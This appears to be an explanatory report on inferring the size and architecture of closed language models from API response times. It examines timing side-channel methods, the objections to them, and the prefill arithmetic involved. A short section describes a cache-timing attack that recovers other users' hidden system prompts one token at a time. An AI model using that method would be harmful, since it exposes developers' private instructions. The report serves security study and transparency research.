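# Inferring the depth and size of commercial language models from API response times

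## What a language model API shows and what it keeps secret

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their most capable models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's software sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer. The customer never receives the model and usually doesn't learn how big it is.

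A model with more layers, or wider ones, does more arithmetic before the first word of its answer appears, and anyone with an account can measure that delay. Researchers have therefore tried to infer a model's design from it. The fullest attempt is NightVision, a method that Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, tested on 32 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They ran these models on their own machines and did not time any commercial service.

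### Layers, width and parameters

A language model handles text as tokens, chunks that are often short words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of transformer layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

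The depth of a model (L) is its number of layers. The width (d), or hidden dimension, is the length of the vector that represents each token. The parameter count (P) is the number of trained weights in the model, and it can be estimated fairly closely from depth and width if a few design ratios are known. For example, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Under the formula used by Ellis and colleagues, each layer has about 2.5 × d² weights for attention and 10.5 × d² for the feed-forward step, for a total of 13 × d², or 218 million. The 32 layers together have 6.98 billion. The tables that convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores add 1.05 billion, which brings the total to the published 8.03 billion.

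Depth alone is a poor guide to a model's size, because the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B has 36 layers and 3.1 billion parameters. Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers but 7.6 billion parameters, because its width is 3,584, compared with 2,048 for the 3B model.

All of these are dense models, in which every token passes through every weight in each layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, so only 3.4 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters are active parameters, meaning they take part in processing that token. The gap is wider in Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion at a time, according to NDTV's *Alibaba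 Unveils Biggest-Ever AI Model Qwen3.8-Max*. This matters when estimating size from response times, because the arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters, and a model can have ten or twenty-five times as many in total without a matching increase in arithmetic.

### One request, timed

A customer's prompt crosses the network to the provider's data centre, where it may wait in a queue until a processor is free. The model then processes the whole prompt before it produces any output, a stage called prefill. Each layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, for every prompt token. Later tokens need these vectors for their attention step, so the server stores them in the key-value cache (KV cache) instead of recomputing them. After prefill, the server takes the first decode step, in which it picks one token from the probabilities and turns it back into text. Decode continues with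 one pass through the model for each further token, using the cache each time. The text travels back to the customer over the network.

A user can measure an API's response time in two ways. Time to first token (TTFT) is the time between sending the request and receiving the first token of the answer. End-to-end latency is the time until the whole answer arrives. The two are nearly equal for a one-token reply but differ greatly for a long reply, at least when the service streams tokens as it produces them.

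The figures below are illustrative, in milliseconds; nobody measured them.

| Stage | 200-token prompt, 300-token answer | 200-token prompt, one-token answer | 30,000-token prompt, one-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, outward | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Queue | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Prefill | 20 | 20 | 3,920 |
| First decode step | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 299 further decode steps | 5,980 | – | – |
| Network, return | 20 | 20 | 20 |
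| **Total** | **6,080** | **100** | **4,000** |
| Prefill as share of total | 0.3% | 20% | 98% |

In an ordinary chat, decode takes almost all of the response time. Cutting the answer to a single token removes the decode time, but with a short prompt the network and the queue still take up most of the remaining time. Only the long prompt with the one-token answer gives a total that is mostly prefill. If a model needed twice as long for prefill and everything else stayed the same, the short one-token request would go from 100 to 120 milliseconds, a change that an unsteady internet connection could easily hide. The long one would go from 4 seconds to nearly 8.

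Decode also slows down in bigger models, so the time taken to generate a long answer also gives information about size. Ellis and colleagues prefer prefill because they find it more predictable. Designers have added optimizations, such as letting several attention heads share one set of keys and values, that change how much work it takes to decode from a filled cache. Prefill time also depends on the input length (ℓ), which the customer controls, and the method relies on how that time grows with ℓ, L and d.

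They built prompts of a chosen length by repeating a fixed passage. For each length, they sent three warm-up requests, then 100 requests that each asked for one token of output, and measured the elapsed time on the client side. They subtracted the time for a one-token prompt from each result to remove network delay and other fixed overhead, then discarded the extremes and averaged the remaining trials. They tested 24 prompt lengths for each model.

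The subtraction works as long as the fixed overhead is the same for every request, which is roughly true on a machine that handles one request at a time. On a public service, the queue changes from second to second. The service may also use prompt caching, which reuses stored work for the part of a prompt it has processed before. This shortens prefill and can distort the measurement.

### What the outsider can see

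A threat model is a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. The attacker here is an ordinary paying customer, who can write any prompt of any length, limit the answer to one token, read the output and time the response. They cannot see the model's weights or internal vectors, which chips the provider uses, how many chips share the work, or what numerical precision they run at. To interpret the response times, the attacker also needs to time reference models, which are open-weight models of known depth and width.

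A timing side channel reveals information through how long a computation takes rather than through its result. The provider doesn't choose to reveal this information, but a customer who receives an answer can also see when it arrives.

NightVision also needs log-probabilities, which some services return along with each token. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. For a probability of 0.25, the natural logarithm is about −1.39. Earlier attacks estimated the width of commercial models using a feature called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Ellis and colleagues write that major providers have since removed or restricted this feature, and they assume an API that gives only the log-probability of the token produced.

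The typical API may reveal even less than this. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) describes it as returning text without token probabilities. The two descriptions of the market conflict, which matters because NightVision estimates the width from log-probabilities and then uses that width in the timing calculation. If an API returns only text, the attacker can still measure response times but has to get the width from somewhere else.

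The attacker also wants to learn more than the model's name. Model fingerprinting, a separate line of work, tries to identify which model from a known list is answering. This doesn't help when the model's design has never been public, which is the case considered here.

### Why companies keep the numbers back

OpenAI used to publish parameter counts. GPT-4, in 2023, was the first model it released without one, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. When OpenAI announced GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it called the model "our largest and most knowledgeable model yet" in the system card (OpenAI, 2025), but declined to give details of its size or of the computing resources used to train it, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported outside estimates of as many as 4 or 5 trillion parameters for GPT-4.5 and as many as 1.8 trillion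 for GPT-4.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their closed models, as NDTV notes, whereas Chinese companies are keen to publish theirs to attract developers. Nondisclosure has started to distort the public record. *Research and Development* (2026), from Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, finds that reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but also that frontier laboratories have stopped reporting them. The flat trend is therefore weak evidence of how large the undisclosed models are.

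Providers treat a model's depth and width as trade secrets partly because these design decisions cost money to get right. Nikolić suggests that providers also want to hide their costs. The parameter count tightly bounds the memory and computation needed to serve a model, so publishing it would let outsiders estimate what an answer costs to produce. This is his interpretation, not something a provider has told him, but it is plausible because a competitor or large customer who knew the cost could compare it with the price.

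Researchers want to know a closed model's parameter count to help explain its performance. Nikolić points out that when a closed model beats an open one, outsiders cannot tell whether the cause is better algorithms, better data or simply more parameters. Auditors and forensic investigators have a different reason. According to Ellis and colleagues, they may come across an unfamiliar API and need to characterize what is running behind it.

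Some people think developers should publish these figures themselves. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) score companies on 100 disclosures and treat model size and architecture as basic information that standard documentation should contain. They expect policymakers, journalists, clients, consumers and investors to use these disclosures. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this is weak evidence about model size in particular, since the index covers everything from training data to whistleblower policies and the 2025 edition changed many of the criteria. One criterion is whether the developer discloses the time and computation the model needs for a specified task on specified hardware. A company that disclosed this in full would be publishing a less noisy version of the measurement that a timing attacker tries to make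 from outside.

### Timing attacks on other people's prompts

The better-known timing attacks on language models reveal other people's text rather than the model's depth or size. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, studied servers that share one key-value cache among many users. If two prompts begin with the same words, the server can reuse the stored keys and values for that opening and return the first token slightly sooner. An attacker can therefore send a guess at how a victim's prompt begins and learn from the delay whether it was right. Guessing one token at a time, Song and colleagues recovered hidden system prompts (an application developer's standing instructions to the model) with an average accuracy of 89%, using about 111 queries per token.

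Both attacks use TTFT, but they differ in most other ways. Song and colleagues need a victim whose requests pass through the same cache, and they look for a small difference in delay that shows whether a prompt is stored. They don't need to know the model's architecture. An attacker trying to infer the architecture needs no victim except the provider, and measures how the delay grows as the prompt gets longer. Caching makes the prompt theft possible but interferes with timing a full prefill. A provider that stopped sharing caches between customers would therefore block the theft without making its models' depth any harder to infer from timing.

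## The claim that response time reveals model size, and the doubts about it

Each layer of a neural network has to wait for the previous one to finish. A processor can do much of the arithmetic within a layer in parallel, but the total running time is still the sum of the layers' times, so a deeper network should take longer. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (Duddu, Samanta and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that uses this relationship to infer a network's depth from its running time.

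They studied image classifiers, not language models, and wanted to learn the depth of a network that a company rents out so they could copy it. Building a close substitute requires searching through an enormous number of possible designs, and knowing the number of layers rules out most of them.

### An attack on image classifiers

Duddu and colleagues timed 100 networks of different depths and parameter counts on one Intel Xeon Gold 5115 server processor, averaging 20 runs of each. They then trained five kinds of statistical model to predict depth from running time. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, did best. Its predictions accounted for about 86% of the variation in depth (R² = 0.865). Its mean squared error was 3.77, so a typical prediction was off by roughly two layers (√3.77 ≈ 1.9).

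They tried the method on three target networks with 9, 11 and 13 layers. The random forest predicted 8.8, 10.15 and 12.8, which all became correct when they rounded up to the next whole number. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have turned 10.15 into 10, leaving two of the three correct. The second-best model, a set of boosted decision trees, predicted 8.1, 10.02 and 12.6, only one of which would have been correct with ordinary rounding. The paper gives no reason for always rounding up, and three networks are too few to show whether the rule is sound or happened to work by chance.

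Running time also rose much faster than depth. The 13-layer network took 0.186 seconds, about five times as long as the 9-layer network's 0.036 seconds, with only 44% more layers. The deeper network also had about four times as many parameters, so a regression that tracked total computation rather than the number of layers could also have put the three networks in the right order.

In the same paper's sample timings, a standard 19-layer image network with 144 million parameters took 0.76 seconds, while a 16-layer variant with 156 million took longer, at 0.86 seconds. Duddu and colleagues attribute such deviations to imperfect parallelism, because the processor cannot do all the work of a big layer at once and so bigger layers take longer. The caption to these timings lists the parameter count as an input to the regression, although the text describes a prediction from time alone. If the regression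 did use the parameter count, the attacker had information that an outsider would not have.

The method also needs reference timings from the same type of processor as the target's. This was a fair assumption in 2018, when cloud services ran most such models on ordinary processors and published the specifications. The attacker took timings from a counter on the machine itself, which measured only the processor time that the neural network used. A remote customer cannot read that counter. Duddu and colleagues proposed a remote version of the attack but did not try it. It treats the response time as the processing time multiplied by a constant, plus the network delay and jitter (random variation in that delay). The attacker would estimate the delay and jitter and filter them out.

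The experiment supports the fairly modest claim that running time narrows down the depth of a small image network to within a couple of layers when the processor is known and the clock is nearly perfect. The principle carries over to language models because a transformer's layers also run in sequence.

### From speed and price to a parameter count

People who want to know the size of a commercial language model have mostly used a rougher method. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, argued that the leading closed models had shrunk by about a factor of ten since GPT-4. He wrote this in December 2024 for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. He had no inside information about the models, and worked from how fast the companies served them and how much they charged. These were his inputs and results:

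| Model | Output tokens per second, per user | Price per million output tokens | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | – | $60 | 1.8 trillion (taken as given) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 | – |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100–150 | $10 | about 200 billion (inferred) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | about 400 billion (inferred) |

GPT-4o was at least 1.8 times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo and cost a third as much, which suggests a smaller model. To estimate how much smaller, Erdil used an internal Epoch model of the cost of running language models. He assumed that an Nvidia H200 chip costs $3 an hour and calculated how fast a provider could generate tokens at each level of cost with GPT-4 and with scaled-down versions of it. A provider needs a model much smaller than GPT-4 to comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second. After allowing for OpenAI's probable markup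 over its chip costs, he settled on about an eighth of GPT-4's size. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, that is 225 billion, which he gave as around 200 billion. He warned that this figure could easily be off by a factor of 2, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion. He estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 400 billion, the top of that range.

The Claude estimate is weaker still. Erdil thought that a very well optimized setup might serve even the original GPT-4 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's speed and price and break even, so the measurements alone were compatible with a 1.8-trillion-parameter model. He lowered the figure to 400 billion because he assumed that Anthropic charges a substantial markup, and because Claude's speed hardly dropped with 100,000 tokens of context. But an attention design that handles long contexts efficiently could keep the speed steady even in a large model.

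Both estimates also rely on the figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, which OpenAI has never confirmed, and they treat the newer models as scaled-down copies of GPT-4. If GPT-4o uses a different fraction of its parameters for each token, it could have quite a different total number of parameters and still run at the same speed.

Output speed reflects decoding, not time to first token, and Erdil considered only short-context requests. Still, his conclusion that the models had become smaller is more believable than his numbers. Open-weight models with 70 and 123 billion parameters had by then outscored the original GPT-4 on benchmarks, so a company no longer needed a trillion parameters to match it.

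No official figure for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears to have come out since, so nobody outside the companies can check his estimates. He also gave a probability of about 80% that most of the next generation of models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and outsiders can't properly score that forecast either. Similar size estimates for the models of 2025 and 2026 seem to appear mainly on discussion forums. Their writers combine speed or price with guesses about which chips the provider uses, and some say they have little confidence in the result.

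### Timing long prompts on a restricted API

Ellis and colleagues make the most ambitious version of the claim. Providers could block the earlier attacks by removing the logit-bias feature, but Ellis and colleagues write that timing "cannot easily be hidden". They conclude that restricting token probabilities will not protect a model's architecture unless providers also defend against timing attacks.

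NightVision's measurement avoids some of the weaknesses of the older ones. Duddu and colleagues used a single average time for each network. NightVision measures how steeply the time rises with prompt length, so a fixed delay doesn't affect the result. It also uses no prices, so the attacker doesn't have to guess profit margins as Erdil did. The timing part of the attack takes about 10 million tokens per target, whereas finding the width takes hundreds of billions.

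The claim also relies on modern language models being similar. Ellis and colleagues found that one slope describes most of the models they timed above about 3 billion parameters, as long as the models use the same kind of layer as Meta's Llama, which is now the most common design. If closed models share that design, an attacker can learn the slope from open models and apply it to closed ones. The resulting estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average for models of that size, but an outsider who doesn't know whether a model has 10 billion parameters or a trillion would still learn a lot from them.

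The statement about hiding has less evidence to support it. It is a remark in the introduction, and the experiments do not include a provider that tries to hide anything.

Measurements of live services provide some support. In 2026, Epoch AI measured the time to first token on the commercial APIs of OpenAI and Anthropic, using prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the delay grew faster as the prompt got longer. On the fitted curve, another 10,000 tokens add 0.14 seconds to the delay for a prompt of 100,000 tokens and 0.32 seconds for a prompt of 1 million. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the delay grew almost linearly, by about 0.13 seconds per 10,000 tokens. Epoch AI infers that the two companies have made very different architectural choices. In full attention, each token attends to all the preceding text, so the work grows with the square of the prompt's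 length. It seems to account for much less of the delay in Claude than in GPT.

That is an inference about the architecture of undisclosed models, drawn from response times that a paying customer can measure. Epoch AI stopped there and did not estimate the depth, width or parameter count of any of the models.

### One measured time, many explanations

Nobody seems to have argued at length against the claim that response time reveals model size, but most of the objections can be drawn from the figures and limits reported by the researchers who took the measurements.

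Many different models could produce the same response time. Ellis and colleagues treat the time for a long prompt as proportional to depth multiplied by width, and two of the open models they studied have nearly the same product. Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers and a width of 3,584 (a product of 100,352), and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers and a width of 2,048 (98,304). The formula therefore predicts almost the same time for both on the same machine, although Qwen3-30B-A3B has 20 more layers and four times as many parameters. More careful timing would not separate them unless the attacker also knew the width.

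The design of the attention step also affects response time. Most layers in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models use a form of attention whose computation grows in proportion to the prompt's length instead of its square. Ellis and colleagues found that these models need a separate slope, and suggest that an attacker might begin by identifying the model's family. That is easy with an open model, whose configuration file gives the design, but with a closed model the design is another unknown.

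NightVision estimates a model's depth from the coefficient on squared prompt length in a curve fitted to response times. When Epoch AI fitted such a curve for Claude Sonnet 5, that coefficient was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. NightVision's formula would therefore badly underestimate Sonnet 5's depth, giving about zero layers or a negative number. The curve's linear term also depends on depth and width, but the formula leaves it out.

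Response times for two of OpenAI's newer models support conflicting conclusions about their relative size. Epoch AI found that GPT-6.1 Sol took 77% longer than GPT-6 Sol to return its first token at about 50,000 tokens, but 13% less time at about 850,000. The squared term in its curve was also 59% smaller. The short-prompt result could suggest that GPT-6.1 Sol is the bigger model, while the squared term could suggest that its depth times its width had fallen by more than half. Both conclusions could be wrong, since a new attention design, different chips or different serving software might each have contributed to the change, and the timings alone cannot show which did.

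Response time also depends on the provider's hardware. If a provider splits each prompt across twice as many chips, prefill ideally takes half as long, and an attacker who doesn't know this will report half as many layers. Ellis and colleagues accept that their timing estimates depend on "a calibrated serving stack", meaning that the attacker has some way to correct for the speed of the provider's system. Other customers' requests also affect response times. Epoch AI suspects that much of the noise in its measurements came from delays such as queueing and routing, and its data for Claude Opus 5 were noisy enough that the shape of the curve remains uncertain.

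The speed of a service is also partly a business decision. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* examines how much faster a provider can serve a model if it accepts a higher cost per token. A provider can therefore run the same model at many speeds, choose one that suits its customers and budget, and change it later. OpenAI describes using GPT-5.6 Sol and its coding tool Codex to build an inference stack (the software and hardware that run the model) with lower latency, more capacity and lower costs. A customer who timed the same model before and after such an improvement could mistake it for a smaller one. A provider that wanted to mislead customers could also add delays on purpose, as Duddu and colleagues pointed out.

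Researchers have checked timing-based estimates against known architectures only on their own machines. Duddu and colleagues used one processor, and Ellis and colleagues ran each model on a single GPU, handling one request at a time. The largest model in the NightVision study has 30 billion parameters, while outside estimates for GPT-4.5 run into the trillions. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the timing estimates on MoE deployments or in varied serving environments, where an attacker would have to use them. Epoch AI measured live services, but nobody outside the companies can check a size estimate based on those measurements because the true architectures are not public.

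These objections weaken an absolute figure, such as "200 billion parameters", more than a comparison. If one company's new model is twice as fast and a third of the price of its old one, it is reasonable to guess that the new model is smaller, although better chips or a smaller markup could account for some of the difference. Timing still contains some information, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 have clearly different curves despite the noise of two public services. The objections cast doubt on inferring the number of layers from those curves.

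### Where the two sides part

The disagreement comes down to five points:

- Ellis and colleagues use one scaling law for nearly all large models with Llama-style layers, while the almost straight curve of Claude Sonnet 5 suggests that some commercial models do not follow it.
- Anyone who knows the width can work out the depth from the slope, but an API that returns only text may give an outsider no good way to find the width.
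- The attack needs a correction for the speed of the provider's hardware, and a customer may have no way of telling a small model from a fast machine.
- The slope is easy to measure on a private machine with one user, whereas a commercial service adds queues, routing and caching that could blur or distort it.
- If timing really is hard to hide, providers have a lasting problem, but if they can disguise it cheaply, the attack works only for as long as they don't bother.

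## How prefill time grows with input length, depth and width

NightVision's scaling law comes from the arithmetic of prefill, which anyone can count by hand from a model's published dimensions.

### Counting the operations

Nearly all of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes 2mnk operations, half of them multiplications and half additions. *Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator* (2025) uses this count in its cost model. During prefill, a dense model applies every weight in a layer once to each of the ℓ prompt tokens, so each weight requires 2ℓ operations.

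A Llama-style layer has seven weight matrices. One produces the queries (the vectors that tokens use to search earlier text) and another produces the output of the attention step. Both are d × d. Two more produce the keys and values and are d × d_kv, where the key-value width d_kv is usually smaller than d because several attention heads share one set of keys and values. The last three make up the feed-forward step and are d × d_ffn, where d_ffn is the feed-forward width. Attention also needs two multiplications that involve no weights, one to compare every query with every key and one to mix the values using the results.

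| Step | Operations per layer |
|---|---|
| Queries and attention output | 4ℓd² |
| Keys and values | 4ℓ·d·d_kv |
| Feed-forward | 6ℓ·d·d_ffn |
| Comparing queries with keys | 2ℓ²d |
| Mixing the values | 2ℓ²d |

The weight matrices therefore require ℓ(4d² + 4d·d_kv + 6d·d_ffn) operations per layer, and attention requires another 4ℓ²d. The whole model requires L times the sum of these two terms. The matrix that turns vectors into token scores adds almost nothing, because the model uses it only for the last token of the prompt.

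Prefill time for both the weight matrices and attention is proportional to depth, so a model with twice as many identical layers takes twice as long at any prompt length. Doubling the widths d, d_kv and d_ffn together quadruples the computation for the weight matrices but only doubles it for attention.

The count for attention is an upper limit, because a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the model discards nearly half of the ℓ² comparisons. Some kernels (the routines that run on the GPU) skip the discarded positions, which cuts the count to about 2ℓ²d, while others compute them anyway. Skipping them lowers the coefficient, but the count still grows with ℓ².

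### The crossover length

For short prompts the weight matrices take most of the work, and for long ones attention does. Setting the two costs equal and dividing by 4ℓd gives the length at which they cross:

ℓ = d + d_kv + 1.5 × d_ffn

Depth cancels out of the crossover length. Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096, a key-value width of 1,024 and a feed-forward width of 14,336, so its crossover is 4,096 + 1,024 + 1.5 × 14,336 = 26,624 tokens. The table gives the operation counts for all 32 layers, including those for masked positions.

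| Prompt length (tokens) | Weight matrices | Attention | Attention's share | Total work if the prompt doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 4% | × 2.1 |
| 8,192 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 24% | × 2.5 |
| 26,624 | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | 50% | × 3.0 |
| 32,768 | 4.6 × 10¹⁴ | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 55% | × 3.1 |
| 131,072 | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 9.0 × 10¹⁵ | 83% | × 3.7 |

Prefill time grows with the square of prompt length only in the limit, though papers often omit that qualification. Even at 131,072 tokens, doubling the prompt doesn't quite quadruple the work. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), which compares transformers with a design whose computation grows linearly, predicts quadratic growth for transformers and measures TTFT on prompts of up to 16,000 tokens. At that length, the weight matrices would still account for more than 60% of the operations in Llama 3.1 8B. *A Systematic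 Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports measurements with the same pattern, in which the feed-forward step usually dominates at typical lengths and attention does so only in extremely long contexts.

Ellis and colleagues place the crossover at a shorter input length than the operation count alone would give, because GPUs run attention less efficiently than large multiplications by weight matrices. They multiply the formula's result by about 0.6, the ratio of the two speeds in their tests, which lowers the crossover for Llama 3.1 8B to about 16,000 tokens. If the kernel skips masked positions, the crossover rises back to about 32,000 tokens, unless the 0.6 already includes that saving, which they don't specify.

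### From operations to seconds

A chip can be slow for two reasons: it has too much arithmetic to do, or it has too much data to fetch from memory. The roofline rule, as *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) states it, estimates both times and takes the longer one:

time = max(operations ÷ peak arithmetic speed, bytes moved ÷ peak memory speed)

During prefill of a long prompt, the chip fetches a weight once and uses it for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed limits how fast it can run. During decode, it fetches the same weight to process a single token, and memory speed is usually the limit. An operation count therefore predicts prefill time fairly well but decode time poorly. A chip that sustained 500 trillion operations per second, an illustrative figure, would need about two seconds to prefill Llama 3.1 8B with 32,768 tokens.

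The formula also assumes that the combined width of the attention heads equals the model's width. This is true of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 heads of 128 numbers each (32 × 128 = 4,096). *Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator* avoids this assumption by multiplying the number of heads by the head size. If that product is a, attention takes 4ℓ²a operations, and the crossover becomes (d/a) × (a + d_kv + 1.5 × d_ffn).

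The difference matters for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Qwen3 4B has a width of 2,560, but its parameter count is correct only if its 32 heads also have 128 numbers each, for a total of 4,096. The same is true of Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose heads total twice its width of 2,048. Its attention therefore takes twice as much computation as Ellis and colleagues' formula predicts. Their law predicts nearly the same time for this model as for Qwen 2.5 7B, but Qwen3-30B-A3B should be noticeably slower on long prompts. An attacker who relied on the law would attribute the extra time to more layers.

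With the head width corrected, the operation count comes close to the measured share of time spent on attention. *VSPrefill* (2026) reports timings of Qwen3 4B on Nvidia H20 chips, in which attention took 57.76 seconds at 256,000 tokens, or 89.5% of the time to first token. The count gives 91% if the kernel skips masked positions and about 95% if it doesn't. At 1 million tokens the measured share was 98.6%, which is also close to the count.

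The square law predicts absolute times less well than proportions. With four times as many tokens, attention should take 16 times as long, or about 15 minutes, but the 1-million-token run took more than an hour, roughly four times the prediction. Something besides the amount of arithmetic must have slowed it down, perhaps memory limits or a different number of chips.

### The fitted law

Ellis and colleagues simplify all this to one term and a constant:

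T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

T is the measured time minus the time for a one-token prompt. Linear regression on reference models of known depth and width gives β and α. For a target model, the attacker measures the slope of T against the square of the input length, ℓ², and divides it by β and the estimated width to get the number of layers.

β converts the product Lℓ²d into seconds. It includes the factor of 4 (or 2) from the operation count, the speed of the chip, the efficiency of the kernel, the numerical precision and the number of chips that share the work. It also takes in design differences between models, such as how many heads share their keys and values. Most of these have nothing to do with the target's depth, so β is only valid for another machine after a correction for speed.

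α is the part of the time that doesn't change with ℓ² in the fit. Some of it is fixed overhead left over after the subtraction. The rest comes from the weight matrices, whose cost grows with ℓ and has no term of its own in the law. Ellis and colleagues leave that term out deliberately, because differences between serving systems would confound a fit with several terms.

The omission is harmless only if the prompts are long enough. Suppose the true time is proportional to ℓ² + cℓ, where c is the corrected crossover. A straight line drawn against ℓ² between two prompt lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ then has a slope that is too steep by a factor of

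1 + c / (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)

For Llama 3.1 8B, Ellis and colleagues' rule gives 24 prompt lengths between about 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. They drop 12, mostly to keep the fit in the range where attention dominates. If those are the 12 shortest, the remaining prompts run from about 20,000 to 32,000 tokens. Multiplying by the weight matrices still takes between a third and 45% of the time for these prompts, and the fitted slope is about 31% too steep.

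This error mostly cancels because Ellis and colleagues scale the prompt lengths to each model's crossover. Every model's slope is therefore too steep by a similar factor, which β absorbs.

This error doesn't cancel when a model can't take long prompts. IBM's Granite 3.0 8B has a corrected crossover of about 14,600 tokens but a context window of only 4,096. Between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, its slope would be about 3.4 times too steep, compared with 1.31 times for the reference models. On this calculation, a 40-layer model would appear to have more than 100 layers. Ellis and colleagues report unusually large errors for Granite 3.0 8B and blame its short context window.

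An attacker also has to choose prompt lengths without knowing the target's crossover, which depends on d_kv and d_ffn as well as d. With the proportions of Llama 3.1 8B, the crossover is 6.5 times the width, or 3.9 times after the correction. If the target has different proportions, the safe choice is to send much longer prompts. At 10 to 20 times the crossover, the slope is only 3% too steep. But the reference models then need prompts that are just as long relative to their own crossovers, and many small open models can't accept them.

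### How well the law fits

When Ellis and colleagues plotted measured time against Lℓ²d, most models fell near a single line. They call the linear model "reasonable, if not perfect" and give no statistic for the scatter around it.

The law breaks down below about 3 billion parameters. Ellis and colleagues suggest that prefill no longer dominates the response time in small models. This is probably because the whole computation is so short. SmolLM2 135M, the smallest model in the study, needs about 1.7 × 10¹² operations at twice its corrected crossover of about 1,800 tokens, and the illustrative chip above would finish them in 3.4 milliseconds. Llama 3.1 8B would take about two seconds at twice its own crossover. A few milliseconds of variation in the serving software would ruin the measurement for SmolLM2 but hardly affect the one for Llama. The crossover can't explain the breakdown, because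 narrow models reach it at shorter inputs.

Older GPT-style models, whose feed-forward step has two matrices instead of three, also follow the law less closely. Ellis and colleagues think these models spend less of their time on large multiplications, so fixed overhead affects the timing more. This can only be part of the explanation, because the feed-forward step belongs to the linear term, which the law leaves out. A smaller feed-forward step should by itself make a square law fit better.

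The clearest exception is Qwen 3.5, in which three layers of linear attention come before each layer of full attention, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). So only a quarter of the layers contribute to the squared term. Qwen 3.5 9B has 32 layers, but with very long prompts the law would give a depth of 8 layers.

Shorter prompts would give a different layer estimate again. Ellis and colleagues' formula gives a corrected crossover of about 14,000 tokens for this model, but it treats every layer as having full attention. If the linear layers otherwise take about as long as ordinary ones, the real crossover is four times as high, around 57,000 tokens. Most of the prefill time for prompts in the range that their rule selects would then go to the weight matrices, and an attacker using the common slope would report about 14 layers. This problem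 doesn't show in Ellis and colleagues' results because they fitted a separate slope for this family.

OLMo 3 7B, from the research institute AI2, alternates full attention with sliding-window attention. Sliding-window attention also removes most of the computation that grows with the square of input length in the layers that use it. The law should therefore badly underestimate the model's depth, but Ellis and colleagues' estimate was off by only about 20%. They don't comment on this. Their serving software may have masked the positions outside the window but still done the arithmetic for them.

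### What other kinds of attention do to the squared term

Designers have several ways of making long prompts cheaper, and all of them shrink or remove the term that the law depends on.

| Type of attention | What each token attends to | Cost per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All earlier tokens | 4ℓ²d |
| Sliding window | The last w tokens | 4ℓwd |
| Sparse | The k positions that an indexer selects | 4ℓkd, plus the indexer |
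| Compressed | A cache shortened by a factor of m | 4ℓ²d ÷ m |
| Linear | A summary of fixed size | Proportional to ℓ |

In a layer with sliding-window attention, attention work grows linearly with prompt length once the prompt is longer than the window. With a window of 2,048 tokens and a prompt of 131,072, the layer does one sixty-fourth of the attention work of a full-attention layer.

The main step of sparse attention is linear in ℓ, but the indexer first has to score the earlier positions to choose among them. The number of scores still grows with ℓ², although each one takes much less compute than full attention. Prefill time therefore still has an ℓ² term, but its coefficient is smaller, depends on the indexer's design, and is of little use for estimating d.

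Compressing the attention cache m to 1 divides the squared term by m, but the term still grows with the square of input length. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, combines compression with sparse attention. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that 41 of its layers have access to the whole context. In 21 of them, an indexer selects 512 entries for each query, and the other 20 attend to a cache compressed 128 to 1. Together, those 20 layers add less than a sixth as much to the squared term as one ordinary layer of the same width.

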